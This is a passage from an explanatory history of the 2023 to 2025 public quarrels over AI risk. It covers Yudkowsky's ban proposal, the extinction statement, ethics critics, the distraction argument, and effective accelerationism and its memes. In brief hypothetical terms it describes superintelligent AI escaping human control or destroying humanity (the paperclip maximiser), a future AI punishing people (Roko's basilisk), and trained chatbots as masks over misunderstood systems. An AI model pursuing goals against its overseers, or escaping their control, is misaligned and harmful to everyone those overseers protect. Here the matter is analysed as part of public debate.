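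Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. In his Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (29 March 2023), he wrote that the pause was better than nothing but that the signers were "asking for too little". He argued that people usually learn to handle a technology by failing, and that the first failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone. He thought making such a system safe could easily take thirty years. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces.

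The most quoted passage of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. If a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at a White House briefing the next day. According to the White House transcript, he quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Reporters laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre laughed too, called his delivery "quite something", and later thanked him for the drama. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* covered the exchange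 as comedy. Jean-Pierre also said that the government had a process under way and had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October. Officials had written the blueprint mainly to deal with problems such as discrimination and privacy, so it did little to address fears of extinction.

Other coverage was hostile. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted countries to threaten nuclear war. He had proposed that countries enforce the ban even against a nuclear power that might retaliate, but not that anyone use nuclear weapons or threaten to. The headline had some basis, because he had also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's practical objection, that the United States or China would start a war if it bombed a data centre on the other's territory, is sounder than its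 summary of his proposal.

Readers on LessWrong argued about the same passage beneath a post of extracts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One wrote that it was not a call for violence, because clear treaties with known penalties tend to prevent wars. Another replied that Yudkowsky's airstrike would hit a country that had never signed the treaty, and someone else compared this to advocating the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The dispute depended on how likely people thought ruin was. A reader who put the risk at about 1% wrote that nearly everyone would agree the proposals were deranged at that level, and nearly everyone would support them at 50%. People who laughed at the airstrikes mostly assumed the risk was low. Yudkowsky wrote as if it were close to 100%, and one commenter complained that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify that.

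The third text, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a former FTX grantee, was a single sentence and proposed no policy. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

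The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 people signed the statement at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not. In the same release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the industry should face immediate risks such as misinformation as well as the risk of extinction. After the talk of airstrikes, the statement made the worry respectable. It also gave critics an obvious reason to ask why executives would describe their own product as a possible cause of human extinction and keep building it.

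### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first footnote of the pause letter cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. But *Stochastic Parrots* described a language model as a system that strings words together from statistical patterns without grasping their meaning. It warned about biased training data, energy use and people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text. A dispute over the paper had ended Timnit Gebru's job at Google.

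Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. When a hiring program unfairly rejects a worker, an employer and a software company have wronged that worker, and talk of powerful digital minds moves attention from those companies to the machine. Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

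The four researchers had themselves recommended some of the letter's measures, including ways to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

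*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) separates two disagreements in this exchange. The first is about whether engineers will eventually build autonomous systems nobody can control. People in the alignment camp generally expect that they will, while those in the ethics camp think this extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. The second is about whom to help first. Alignment researchers tend to think like utilitarians and count everyone who might be affected, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to the people who are worst off now.

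Anyone who shares both the priorities and the forecast of Gebru and her co-authors will consider the pause letter a waste of attention. But people who share the priorities may disagree if they reject the forecast, because an extinction would also kill the poor. The forecast therefore matters most, and the March 2023 reply contained little argument about it beyond calling the digital minds imaginary. That dismissal looked stronger in 2023 than it does now, though the complaint about biased and exploitative systems does not depend on it.

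### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly that the fear of runaway AI comes from a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism (the use of technology to remake human bodies and minds), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres made this argument in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written for Truthdig soon after the OpenAI boardroom crisis of November 2023.

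Torres begins with a longtermist calculation. If humanity spreads through space, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the far future, many of them perhaps as digital minds in computer simulations. A longtermist who wants to do the most good should therefore try to bring that future about. A superhuman AI could help to build it if its aims were right, but would destroy it and us if they were wrong. In Torres's account, longtermists want to slow AI down to protect this utopia. Accelerationists also want to spread through space, and differ mainly in thinking that AI poses almost no danger and that governments should not interfere. Torres calls this a family dispute, and says that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, the two groups would be an inch apart and both would be about three feet from the researchers who study the harm AI does now.

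The history is partly right, as Yudkowsky's years among the Extropians show. Torres can also quote leading longtermists. William MacAskill, for example, wrote that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good.

The TESCREAL argument doesn't explain why many people fear AI. Yudkowsky's essay in Time is about the deaths of people alive now, and its most personal passage concerns whether a particular child will grow up. One can object to that child's death without having a view on digital minds in distant galaxies. Hinton and Bengio came to the worry through decades of work on neural networks. The acronym also groups people who want a worldwide ban on large training runs with people who want no restrictions at all, so it is a poor predictor of which policies someone will support. Torres would answer that both groups neglect the people AI already hurts,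 which is a fair criticism of some of them.

Some critics went further and traced every concern about alignment to eugenics. Bristow and colleagues declined to judge how far such ideologies had shaped the field, but noted that even critics of TESCREAL admit they are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs. They suggested separating AI safety in general from one school's version of it. A person can reject the plan to fill the universe with digital people and still want to know whether an AI system will obey its operators.

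### Hype, decoys and the distraction argument

Talk of extinction can be useful to AI companies whether or not the danger is real. It implies that their products are immensely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It lets executives present themselves as the people to consult. It may also make regulatory capture easier, or focus regulators on a hypothetical future system instead of on copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues collected these charges from many critics and added that newspapers also profit from a dramatic story.

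However, the fact that a company benefits from a warning is weak evidence of its motive, and companies can also benefit from playing down the risk. Meta's leaders did not sign the one-sentence statement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta gave away the weights of its main models and had much to lose from rules on powerful ones, so anyone who dismisses an executive's warning about extinction because of the executive's interests would have to dismiss Clegg's reassurance for the same reason.

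The most common form of the objection is that extinction talk distracts people from the harm AI does today. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from editorials, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
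2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
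|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not necessarily. Money can pay for work on present and future harms |
| Executives dominate policy | Partly. Academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement | Unlikely. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries | It could, if they push for self-regulation |
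| Companies steer discussion to the future | Little evidence. Google's chief executive publicly condemned its image generator's biased output | Unlikely. OpenAI whistleblowers accused it of using contracts to suppress warnings | Somewhat, if companies play down present harm |
| Politicians legislate for the future | Mostly not. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes | Evidence against. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

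Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the second premise as a general rule, because concern about one risk can draw attention to others. They accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator might spend its effort on removing bias from training data, which would do little about a system that escapes control. They concluded that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported".

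One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their evidence is strongest on investment, since ChatGPT's success would have attracted money even without talk of extinction. It is weaker on companies, because an executive can apologise for an embarrassing product one week and warn about superintelligence the next without either statement revealing what the company's lobbyists ask for in private. The examples from California show that politicians continued to act on present harm. But the argument depends on how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and neither side has evidence of that.

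A narrower complaint is harder to dismiss. Critics on the ethics side say that the alignment camp has more money, recruits better on university campuses and has placed more sympathetic people in government. Unlike public concern, these resources are scarce. A student who joins one group is unavailable to the other, and a minister's time is limited. Even if this complaint is right, it concerns the drawbacks of talking about extinction and leaves open whether the danger is real.

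### Testing the distraction claim on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some described its immediate effects on society and others stressed its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks concerned them. They published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

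Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants worried much more about these harms than about extinction, even after reading dramatic warnings, according to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce "alertness to present problems".

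Hoes seems unlikely to have wanted this result for the sake of the safety camp, since she announced it on social media by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objected to the phrase and observed that any bias she had was against that camp.

With a sample this large, the researchers would probably have noticed a sizeable drop in concern. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from reading about extinction for three years. Participants could also express worry about every danger, because they did not have to divide a budget or choose which of two bills to debate. The experiments are evidence against the claim that extinction stories make people less concerned about other dangers, but they did not measure the effects on research grants, parliamentary time or newspaper front pages, which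 is where Gebru and her allies had said the damage was.

The public's priorities may be a bigger problem for the people who wrote the open letters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI. Campaigners whose main fear is extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms their critics wanted discussed.

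### A quarrel among people who wanted regulation

Party allegiance was a poor guide to who took which side in 2023. The signatories of the one-sentence statement included the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the liberal law professor Laurence Tribe. Gebru and her co-authors attacked the pause letter from the left. Both sides hoped to persuade the Biden administration. Musk was the obvious exception, and the lists of signatories give people's jobs but don't show how they vote. But the pause letter's requests for new regulators, public funding and corporate liability would have fitted easily into a centre-left manifesto. Accelerationists had a different objection to the letters, because they opposed any restraint at all.

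According to Bristow and colleagues, the ethics and alignment camps both thought that technology companies neglected their responsibilities, blamed competitive pressure and supported many of the same rules. Because they agreed on remedies and were approaching the same officials, funders and reporters, the order of priorities became more important. Ethics researchers called the other side's concerns a fetish and a pseudo-religion. People on the alignment side called bias and discrimination "pet issues", and some gloated when their own ideas got press attention. The dispute had two signs of a culture war, attacks on motives and labels used in place of arguments, but it was not yet tied to party. As late as September 2024, Bristow and colleagues could write that partisan politics had not entirely taken over the divide, since both the left and the right included people who feared uncontrollable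 AI and people who dismissed the danger.

Several people tried to end the quarrel. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, published a joint letter calling for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Bristow and colleagues proposed that governments give separate teams responsibility for separate risks, so that nobody has to rank them. They also wanted opponents to design experiments together to test the claims they dispute. Another suggestion was for people to act as "surprising validators", who say in public when the other side is right. An ethics researcher might concede that recent progress in AI is not all snake oil, and an alignment researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss discrimination or talk constantly about p(doom).

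Some ethics researchers had asked the alignment camp to admit that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. This was the easiest concession available, because someone can make it without giving up any belief about the danger. It is harder to see what the ethics camp could offer in return. To a person who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy, compromise means giving half the available attention to a fantasy, and some critics rejected the idea that there was value on "both sides". In July 2023 Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", published an essay titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*.

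Bristow and colleagues thought most people in the field would welcome a truce. But they withheld some references to protect individuals, and they thanked the people who commented on their draft without naming them, because the subject was too sensitive.

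## Effective accelerationism and its memes, 2022–2024

Ethics and alignment researchers both wanted governments to restrain AI companies, while effective accelerationists wanted the companies to speed up. Their movement, e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter in spring 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and peaked in late 2023. Its arguments from physics have not lasted well, but its vocabulary has spread so far that people who have never heard of the movement now call each other "doomers".

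### From joke to rave

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" and invited readers to join. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis. Jezos and three other pseudonymous users, Bayeslord, Zestular and Creatine Cycle, published a newsletter the same month. The founders credit the original post to another pseudonym, Swarthy. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom some accounts name as the founder, was an admirer who took up the label later.

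The first half of the name mocked effective altruism. Jezos told followers that "Giving money to charity is a waste" and urged them to invest in startups instead, Mother Jones reported. The second half came from the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as an autonomous force that was remaking society and might eventually dispense with humans. Writers from Land's old scene found his cheerful successors absurd. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), one of them recalled that many had seen e/acc from the start as "a centrist accelerationism". He was therefore delighted when Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, objected to criticism of the movement by saying he was a moderate Democrat and e/acc was nonpartisan.

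To join, a person only had to add "e/acc" to a display name, as Andreessen and Tan did. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the movement to raise birth rates, looked for an organisation to ally with. According to Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (2024), he found no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network of people who used the name. Other groups had labels too, and Studio Dirt reported that one Twitter user described all these labels as "pronouns for tech people".

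In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right, so the e/acc suffix was more a sign of belonging to the group than a guide to how someone voted. Jezos thought the culture war between left and right was over and that the new one was about growth.

In November 2023, hundreds of supporters of effective accelerationism danced under giant banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". The musician Grimes played a set, although she said she deeply disagreed with the movement and wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory". That March, she had warned its founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving people at nonprofits to campaign for regulation.

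### "The will of the universe"

The founders' fullest statement of their doctrine is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos posted in July 2022. It goes roughly like this:

1. When an outside source of energy drives a collection of matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. The founders take this idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation.
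2. Living things do this well, and they do more of it by multiplying. The universe therefore favours life, and also intelligence, which helps life find energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
4. People should help this process along and stop trying to control it from above.

The founders of effective accelerationism say that following the "will of the universe" means letting markets determine what AI is for. They also say they have no special loyalty to human bodies. They think intelligence must move into machines to reach the stars, and that an ancestral species that feared its descendants would have kept humans from existing.

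England's theory builds on a result that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. If the process heats its surroundings and raises their entropy by ΔS, then, in suitable units,

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^ΔS

Friction from a billiard shot warms the table slightly. On the scale of atoms, that is a huge increase in entropy, so nobody ever sees the balls roll back to where they started. England used a more general version of this principle to compare two possible futures of one system. Which is more likely depends on how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily each could revert, how much energy the system dissipates on the way there, and how consistent that amount is. If everything else is equal, the future with more dissipation is more likely. The founders repeated this conclusion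 without the condition that everything else be equal. They also cited a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which conflates three separate results.

In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong member who found no mistake in England's derivation tried to use it to make a prediction. Sunlight warms the Earth and leaves as heat. Plants and animals use some of the energy in between, but nearly all of it would have become heat anyway, so life barely changes the total dissipation. Lifeless Mercury dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth because it is much smaller but much closer to the Sun. To learn whether life will arise on a planet, a scientist still has to study the planet's chemistry.

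The theory fits the universe as a whole even less well. It applies to systems that receive useful energy from outside, and the universe has no known outside source. Entropy is also a strange thing to maximise, because throwing matter into a black hole would produce more of it than using that matter to build a civilisation. Most of the entropy in the observable universe belongs to its outer horizon and to black holes, and stars rank only tenth in the inventory that the LessWrong critic used.

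A defender could answer that the founders want useful results from all that energy and mention entropy only as a by-product. Their text supports this in places, since they also write of turning energy into "utility". But thermodynamics has no quantity called utility, so an argument that relies on it depends on what people value, which physics doesn't determine.

Even if the founders' physics were correct, it would not establish what people should do. High infant mortality was natural for a long time, and people fought it with great success. A reader who commented on the founders' notes imagined a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will nourish other living things. According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc?*, some e/acc supporters reply that people who fight the universe will lose. That replaces a claim about what is good with a claim about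 what is inevitable. Acceleration would not need a movement if it were inevitable, and the founders themselves fear that regulators can stop it. If regulators can, the founders need some other reason for wanting it.

One part of the doctrine does not depend on the physics. The founders argue that central planners work from crude models of a chaotic world, and that a society that lets people try many things will adapt better than one that suppresses variety. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case for markets long before. The argument is a good one for most technologies, but selection works only if something remains after the failures, and the fear about advanced AI is that a single failure could destroy everything.

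Critics accused Jezos of accepting human extinction because he was comfortable with machines as our successors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called this a smear, writing that Jezos did not expect AI to kill everyone and thought a world with less consciousness would be worse. On this reading, he differed from the people he mocked mainly in trusting markets to keep AI aligned. His notes offer little support for that trust. In them, he predicts that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but a mindless machine that copied itself across the galaxy would burn just as much energy.

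### Andreessen's list of enemies

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, gave accelerationism its largest audience. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in many AI companies. His manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

He showed little interest in their physics and valued human beings much more than they did. In his version, the "techno-capital machine" works for people, who remain the "apex predator" and could number 50 billion or more. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and that preventing such an AI from existing was "a form of murder".

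Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen described a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He said it had operated under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", and that many of its ideas came from communism. This put Yudkowsky and Gebru on the same side, although they did not see themselves as allies. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he then said the people who held those ideas suffered from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

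He gave no argument about whether engineers can control the aims of an AI system. A reader could conclude that a technical forecast about AI belonged with corporate sustainability targets and social media moderation, and that a sensible person would accept or reject all three together. This grouping did more than the movement's appeals to physics to make fear of runaway AI a culture-war issue. It gave investors who already resented content moderators a reason to dislike alignment researchers without reading their work.

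Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" got a mixed reception even among people who liked technology. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case about the harm of slowing innovation if he had stopped after the passage on saving lives. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as mostly an attack on his opponents. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called himself a different kind of techno-optimist, one who thought people had to work for a good future and could not just declare it inevitable.

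### Forbes names Beff Jezos

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Specialists at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and confirmed that the voices matched. Forbes said the public had an interest in knowing who he was. Others called it doxing, which means exposing a person's identity against their will, and Fortune (2023) described it as both identification and doxing.

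Verdon's company, Extropic, had co-sponsored the rave. It was designing AI hardware based on thermodynamics and had raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Verdon therefore had a commercial interest in his claim that thermodynamics demanded more AI. Accelerationists had accused AI companies that asked for regulation of a similar conflict of interest.

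The unmasking made Verdon more famous. Lex Fridman interviewed him before the end of the month. In episode 76 of his podcast, Lonsdale presented e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to the "degrowth and doomer movements".

### Where the memes came from

The worried had invented many of the jokes themselves. They wanted to explain a strange idea quickly, or to laugh at their own gloom.

The paperclip maximiser comes from a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He chose a ridiculous goal to show that a machine can be highly intelligent without having aims people would approve of, and that it could destroy us without hating us. But people who hear the story without the argument tend to take it as a literal prediction about paperclips. Critics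 also turned such stories against Silicon Valley. In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote that its executives feared a similar AI, one that covers the world in strawberry fields, because it behaved like their own companies.

**Roko's basilisk.** In 2010 a LessWrong user, Roko, suggested that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. The threat would supposedly work on anyone who had read about it, so it was named after a mythical monster that kills with its gaze. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic on the site for five years, which made it famous. Outsiders still use it to portray the rationalists as a sect with a vengeful god, though reports of panicking readers were exaggerated. The argument has an obvious flaw, because once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change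 what they did. The machine would have a reason to punish them only under an unusual theory of rational choice. The case for AI risk doesn't depend on the basilisk, which if anything gives believers a reason to support accelerationism.

P(doom), the rationalists' shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, dates from at least 2009, when it appeared in a comment on LessWrong. It spread widely in 2023. By January 2024 one writer worried about AI wanted to abolish the term, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. Some people use the number for extinction within ten years and others for extinction at any time. Some include a future in which humans survive but lose control. Two people who both think that future very likely could therefore report 90% and 5%, and conclude that they disagree. E/acc supporters replied that the numbers were made up, and the objection has some merit. If a person says 10%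 but may be wrong about the odds by a factor of ten either way, the range is about 1% to 53%. That is too wide to settle an argument about policy, but it doesn't justify treating the danger as zero.

The label "doomer" came mostly from outside the group it described. The word already referred to people who expected social or environmental collapse, and it echoes "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a forum post from the worried side, reports that a few people at a party each defined an AI doomer differently. It mainly objects that the word turns a belief that evidence might change into an identity that people defend. Accelerationists used the word freely. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for example, a young founder called the decision a "doomer terrorist opening salvo".

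**"Decel"** is an insult that rhymes with "incel", the name for men who blame women for their lack of sex. A variant, "safetycel", makes the allusion explicit. "Decel" covers someone who wants a worldwide ban on large training runs, someone who wants a safety test before release, and a timid manager at a big technology company.

**The shoggoth.** Shoggoths are shapeless slaves who bring down their makers' civilisation in H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. On 30 December 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the Twitter user TetraspaceWest drew two of these tentacled monsters. One represented GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The other was the same monster wearing a small smiley mask, representing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce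 the kind they prefer. The joke is that a chatbot's good manners are a thin cover over something nobody understands.

Another user soon added labels for each stage of training, and the drawing became a teaching aid. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used it in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views, and slides for the RLHF Book, a course on the training method, still include it. In 2023 an AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop told a New York Times reporter that it was "the most important meme in A.I.", according to an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). Fans made the shoggoth cute, with mugs, badges and soft toys, which made it harder to dread. It never became much of a weapon against people worried about AI.

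### What ridicule does

*Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024), the best study of these memes, draws on 1,271 posts and 630 images from X that linked shoggoths with AI. Some people used the picture to explain how a language model works. Others used it to show that they belonged, because only someone who followed the subject would get the joke. Goujon and Ricci compare the early drawings to a shibboleth, a password that separates insiders from outsiders. P(doom) worked the same way among people worried about AI, some of whom opened conversations by asking each other how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

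Insults also mark membership, and they take less effort than arguments. A critic has to know something about training to answer the claim that engineers cannot reliably set a system's aims. Typing "doomer" takes a second, but replying to it may take a page, so a reader scrolling past sees one person joking and another lecturing.

A joke may also make no claim that can be refuted. When reporters in the White House briefing room laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction, nobody had said he was wrong, so he had nothing to answer. Verdon repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". A member disputing this would have had to discuss whether the movement was a death cult, which was unlikely to win people over.

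Experiments on humour suggest that ridiculing a few people may discourage a much larger audience from joining them. Leslie Janes and James Olson reported in *Jeer Pressure* (2000) that students who had watched someone ridicule another person became more conformist and more afraid of failure than students who had watched a person mock himself. But people may also dismiss an argument made as a joke. In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi and colleagues reported that students paid attention to funny messages about social issues but tended to discount them as jokes.

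Neither experiment concerned AI. Goujon and Ricci traced how a meme spread but did not measure whether it changed anyone's opinion. The meme they chose was also one that insiders had made about machines, rather than an insult aimed at people. There is no good experimental evidence on whether words like "doomer" made readers take existential risk less seriously, or on how many researchers kept quiet for fear of the label. The insults plausibly mattered most inside the industry, where people had colleagues and investors to impress, and much less among the public, who seldom saw them.

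Many critics ridiculed the accelerationists in return. Gebru called them "absolutely bonkers". In Citation Needed, Molly White dismissed both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen and Grosser, 2023), the artist Ben Grosser redacted Andreessen's essay until little remained except "growth", "markets" and "more". One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum jeered that e/acc thought itself brave and masculine but was weak and cowardly, because it told people to surrender to the universe.

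Some of the mockery contains an argument. The LessWrong critic of e/acc's physics wrote that measuring a civilisation by its entropy is like judging a chef's meal by how much excrement it becomes. The critic was rude, but was arguing that e/acc confuses a by-product of worthwhile activity with its purpose, which Verdon could dispute. Nobody can expand "decel" or "death cult" into an argument like this. White's remark about a thin cover falls somewhere in between, since it is a claim about motives.

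### The case for speed

Beneath the jokes, accelerationists had three serious points. The first was the cost of delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 20 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive, so the delay saves as many lives as it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by

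20 million / 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

This calculation includes only people alive now, not the future generations that longtermists care about. By its logic, someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk by a whole percentage point should want the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible or the year would be wasted should not. Andreessen's charge of murder therefore assumes that delay would not reduce the risk enough to justify it, which is what his opponents disputed. But they also had to consider the harm a delay could do, since a long pause that achieved nothing would be a disaster for people with treatable diseases.

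Accelerationists could also point to harm from past caution. Andreessen's main example was nuclear power. He wrote that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian reactors, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, particularly on clean air. Still, his larger point is sound, because countries that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. The New Atlantis added the case of encryption, which the American government once treated as a munition and restricted for export until programmers fought for the right to share it. These examples show that regulators can badly misjudge a technology. But regulators could be too lax about AI as well as too cautious, and AI, unlike a reactor, might be able to copy itself.

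The third point, about concentrated power, is the hardest for the safety camp to answer. Rules strict enough to stop dangerous AI might leave control of the technology to a few licensed companies and the officials who supervise them. The founders warn in their notes that top-down control fails when the people in charge are corrupt. Many safety advocates share this worry. Andrew Critch, who thinks AI threatens humanity with extinction, told Dodds that a representative group of people should be able to refuse a dangerous system before anyone builds it. The two sides disagree about what happens if power is spread out. Many competing systems are safer than one if markets keep them in check, but if a single system could cause irreversible harm, every additional developer raises the chance that someone will build it.

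Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a more cautious optimism in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it did harm. But he thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies, because it might produce minds that replace humans as the most capable beings on the planet. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for "defence", and also for "decentralisation" and "democracy". He wanted people to speed up whatever helps defenders more than attackers, rather than speed up or slow down everything. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

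D/acc appeals to people in several camps because it lets them favour progress without favouring all of it. But sorting technologies by their effects is difficult. A program that finds security flaws, for example, helps whoever uses it first. Defences may also fail against a system much more capable than the people defending themselves. In January 2025 Buterin went further, suggesting legal liability for harm done by AI and, as a last resort, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. An accelerationist who liked d/acc in 2023 might have called that a "decel" proposal.

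The gap between the camps was often smaller than their insults suggested. Most safety advocates like technology, as Justen observed. Bayeslord said he never again wanted to read that e/acc opposed alignment work, which he considered valuable "reliability engineering". He just wanted the "apocalyptoids and the power hungry" to lose. But Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Dodds that e/acc comforted highly paid researchers who were automating other people's jobs, because it cast them as heroes in a cosmic story.

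### The label after its peak

When Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the games entrepreneur Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism by name, and technology investors looked forward to lighter regulation. People who wanted faster AI development no longer needed an anonymous account to make their case. According to Justen, the name was fading, but it still attracted critics. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accused Verdon and Andreessen of subordinating human dignity to technology.

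On 1 January 2026 a16z reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast about Andreessen's essay. In its description, the firm promises growth, progress and abundance but doesn't mention enemies or e/acc. The insults were more durable than the movement, and by autumn 2026 the federal government was making its own memes.

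## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

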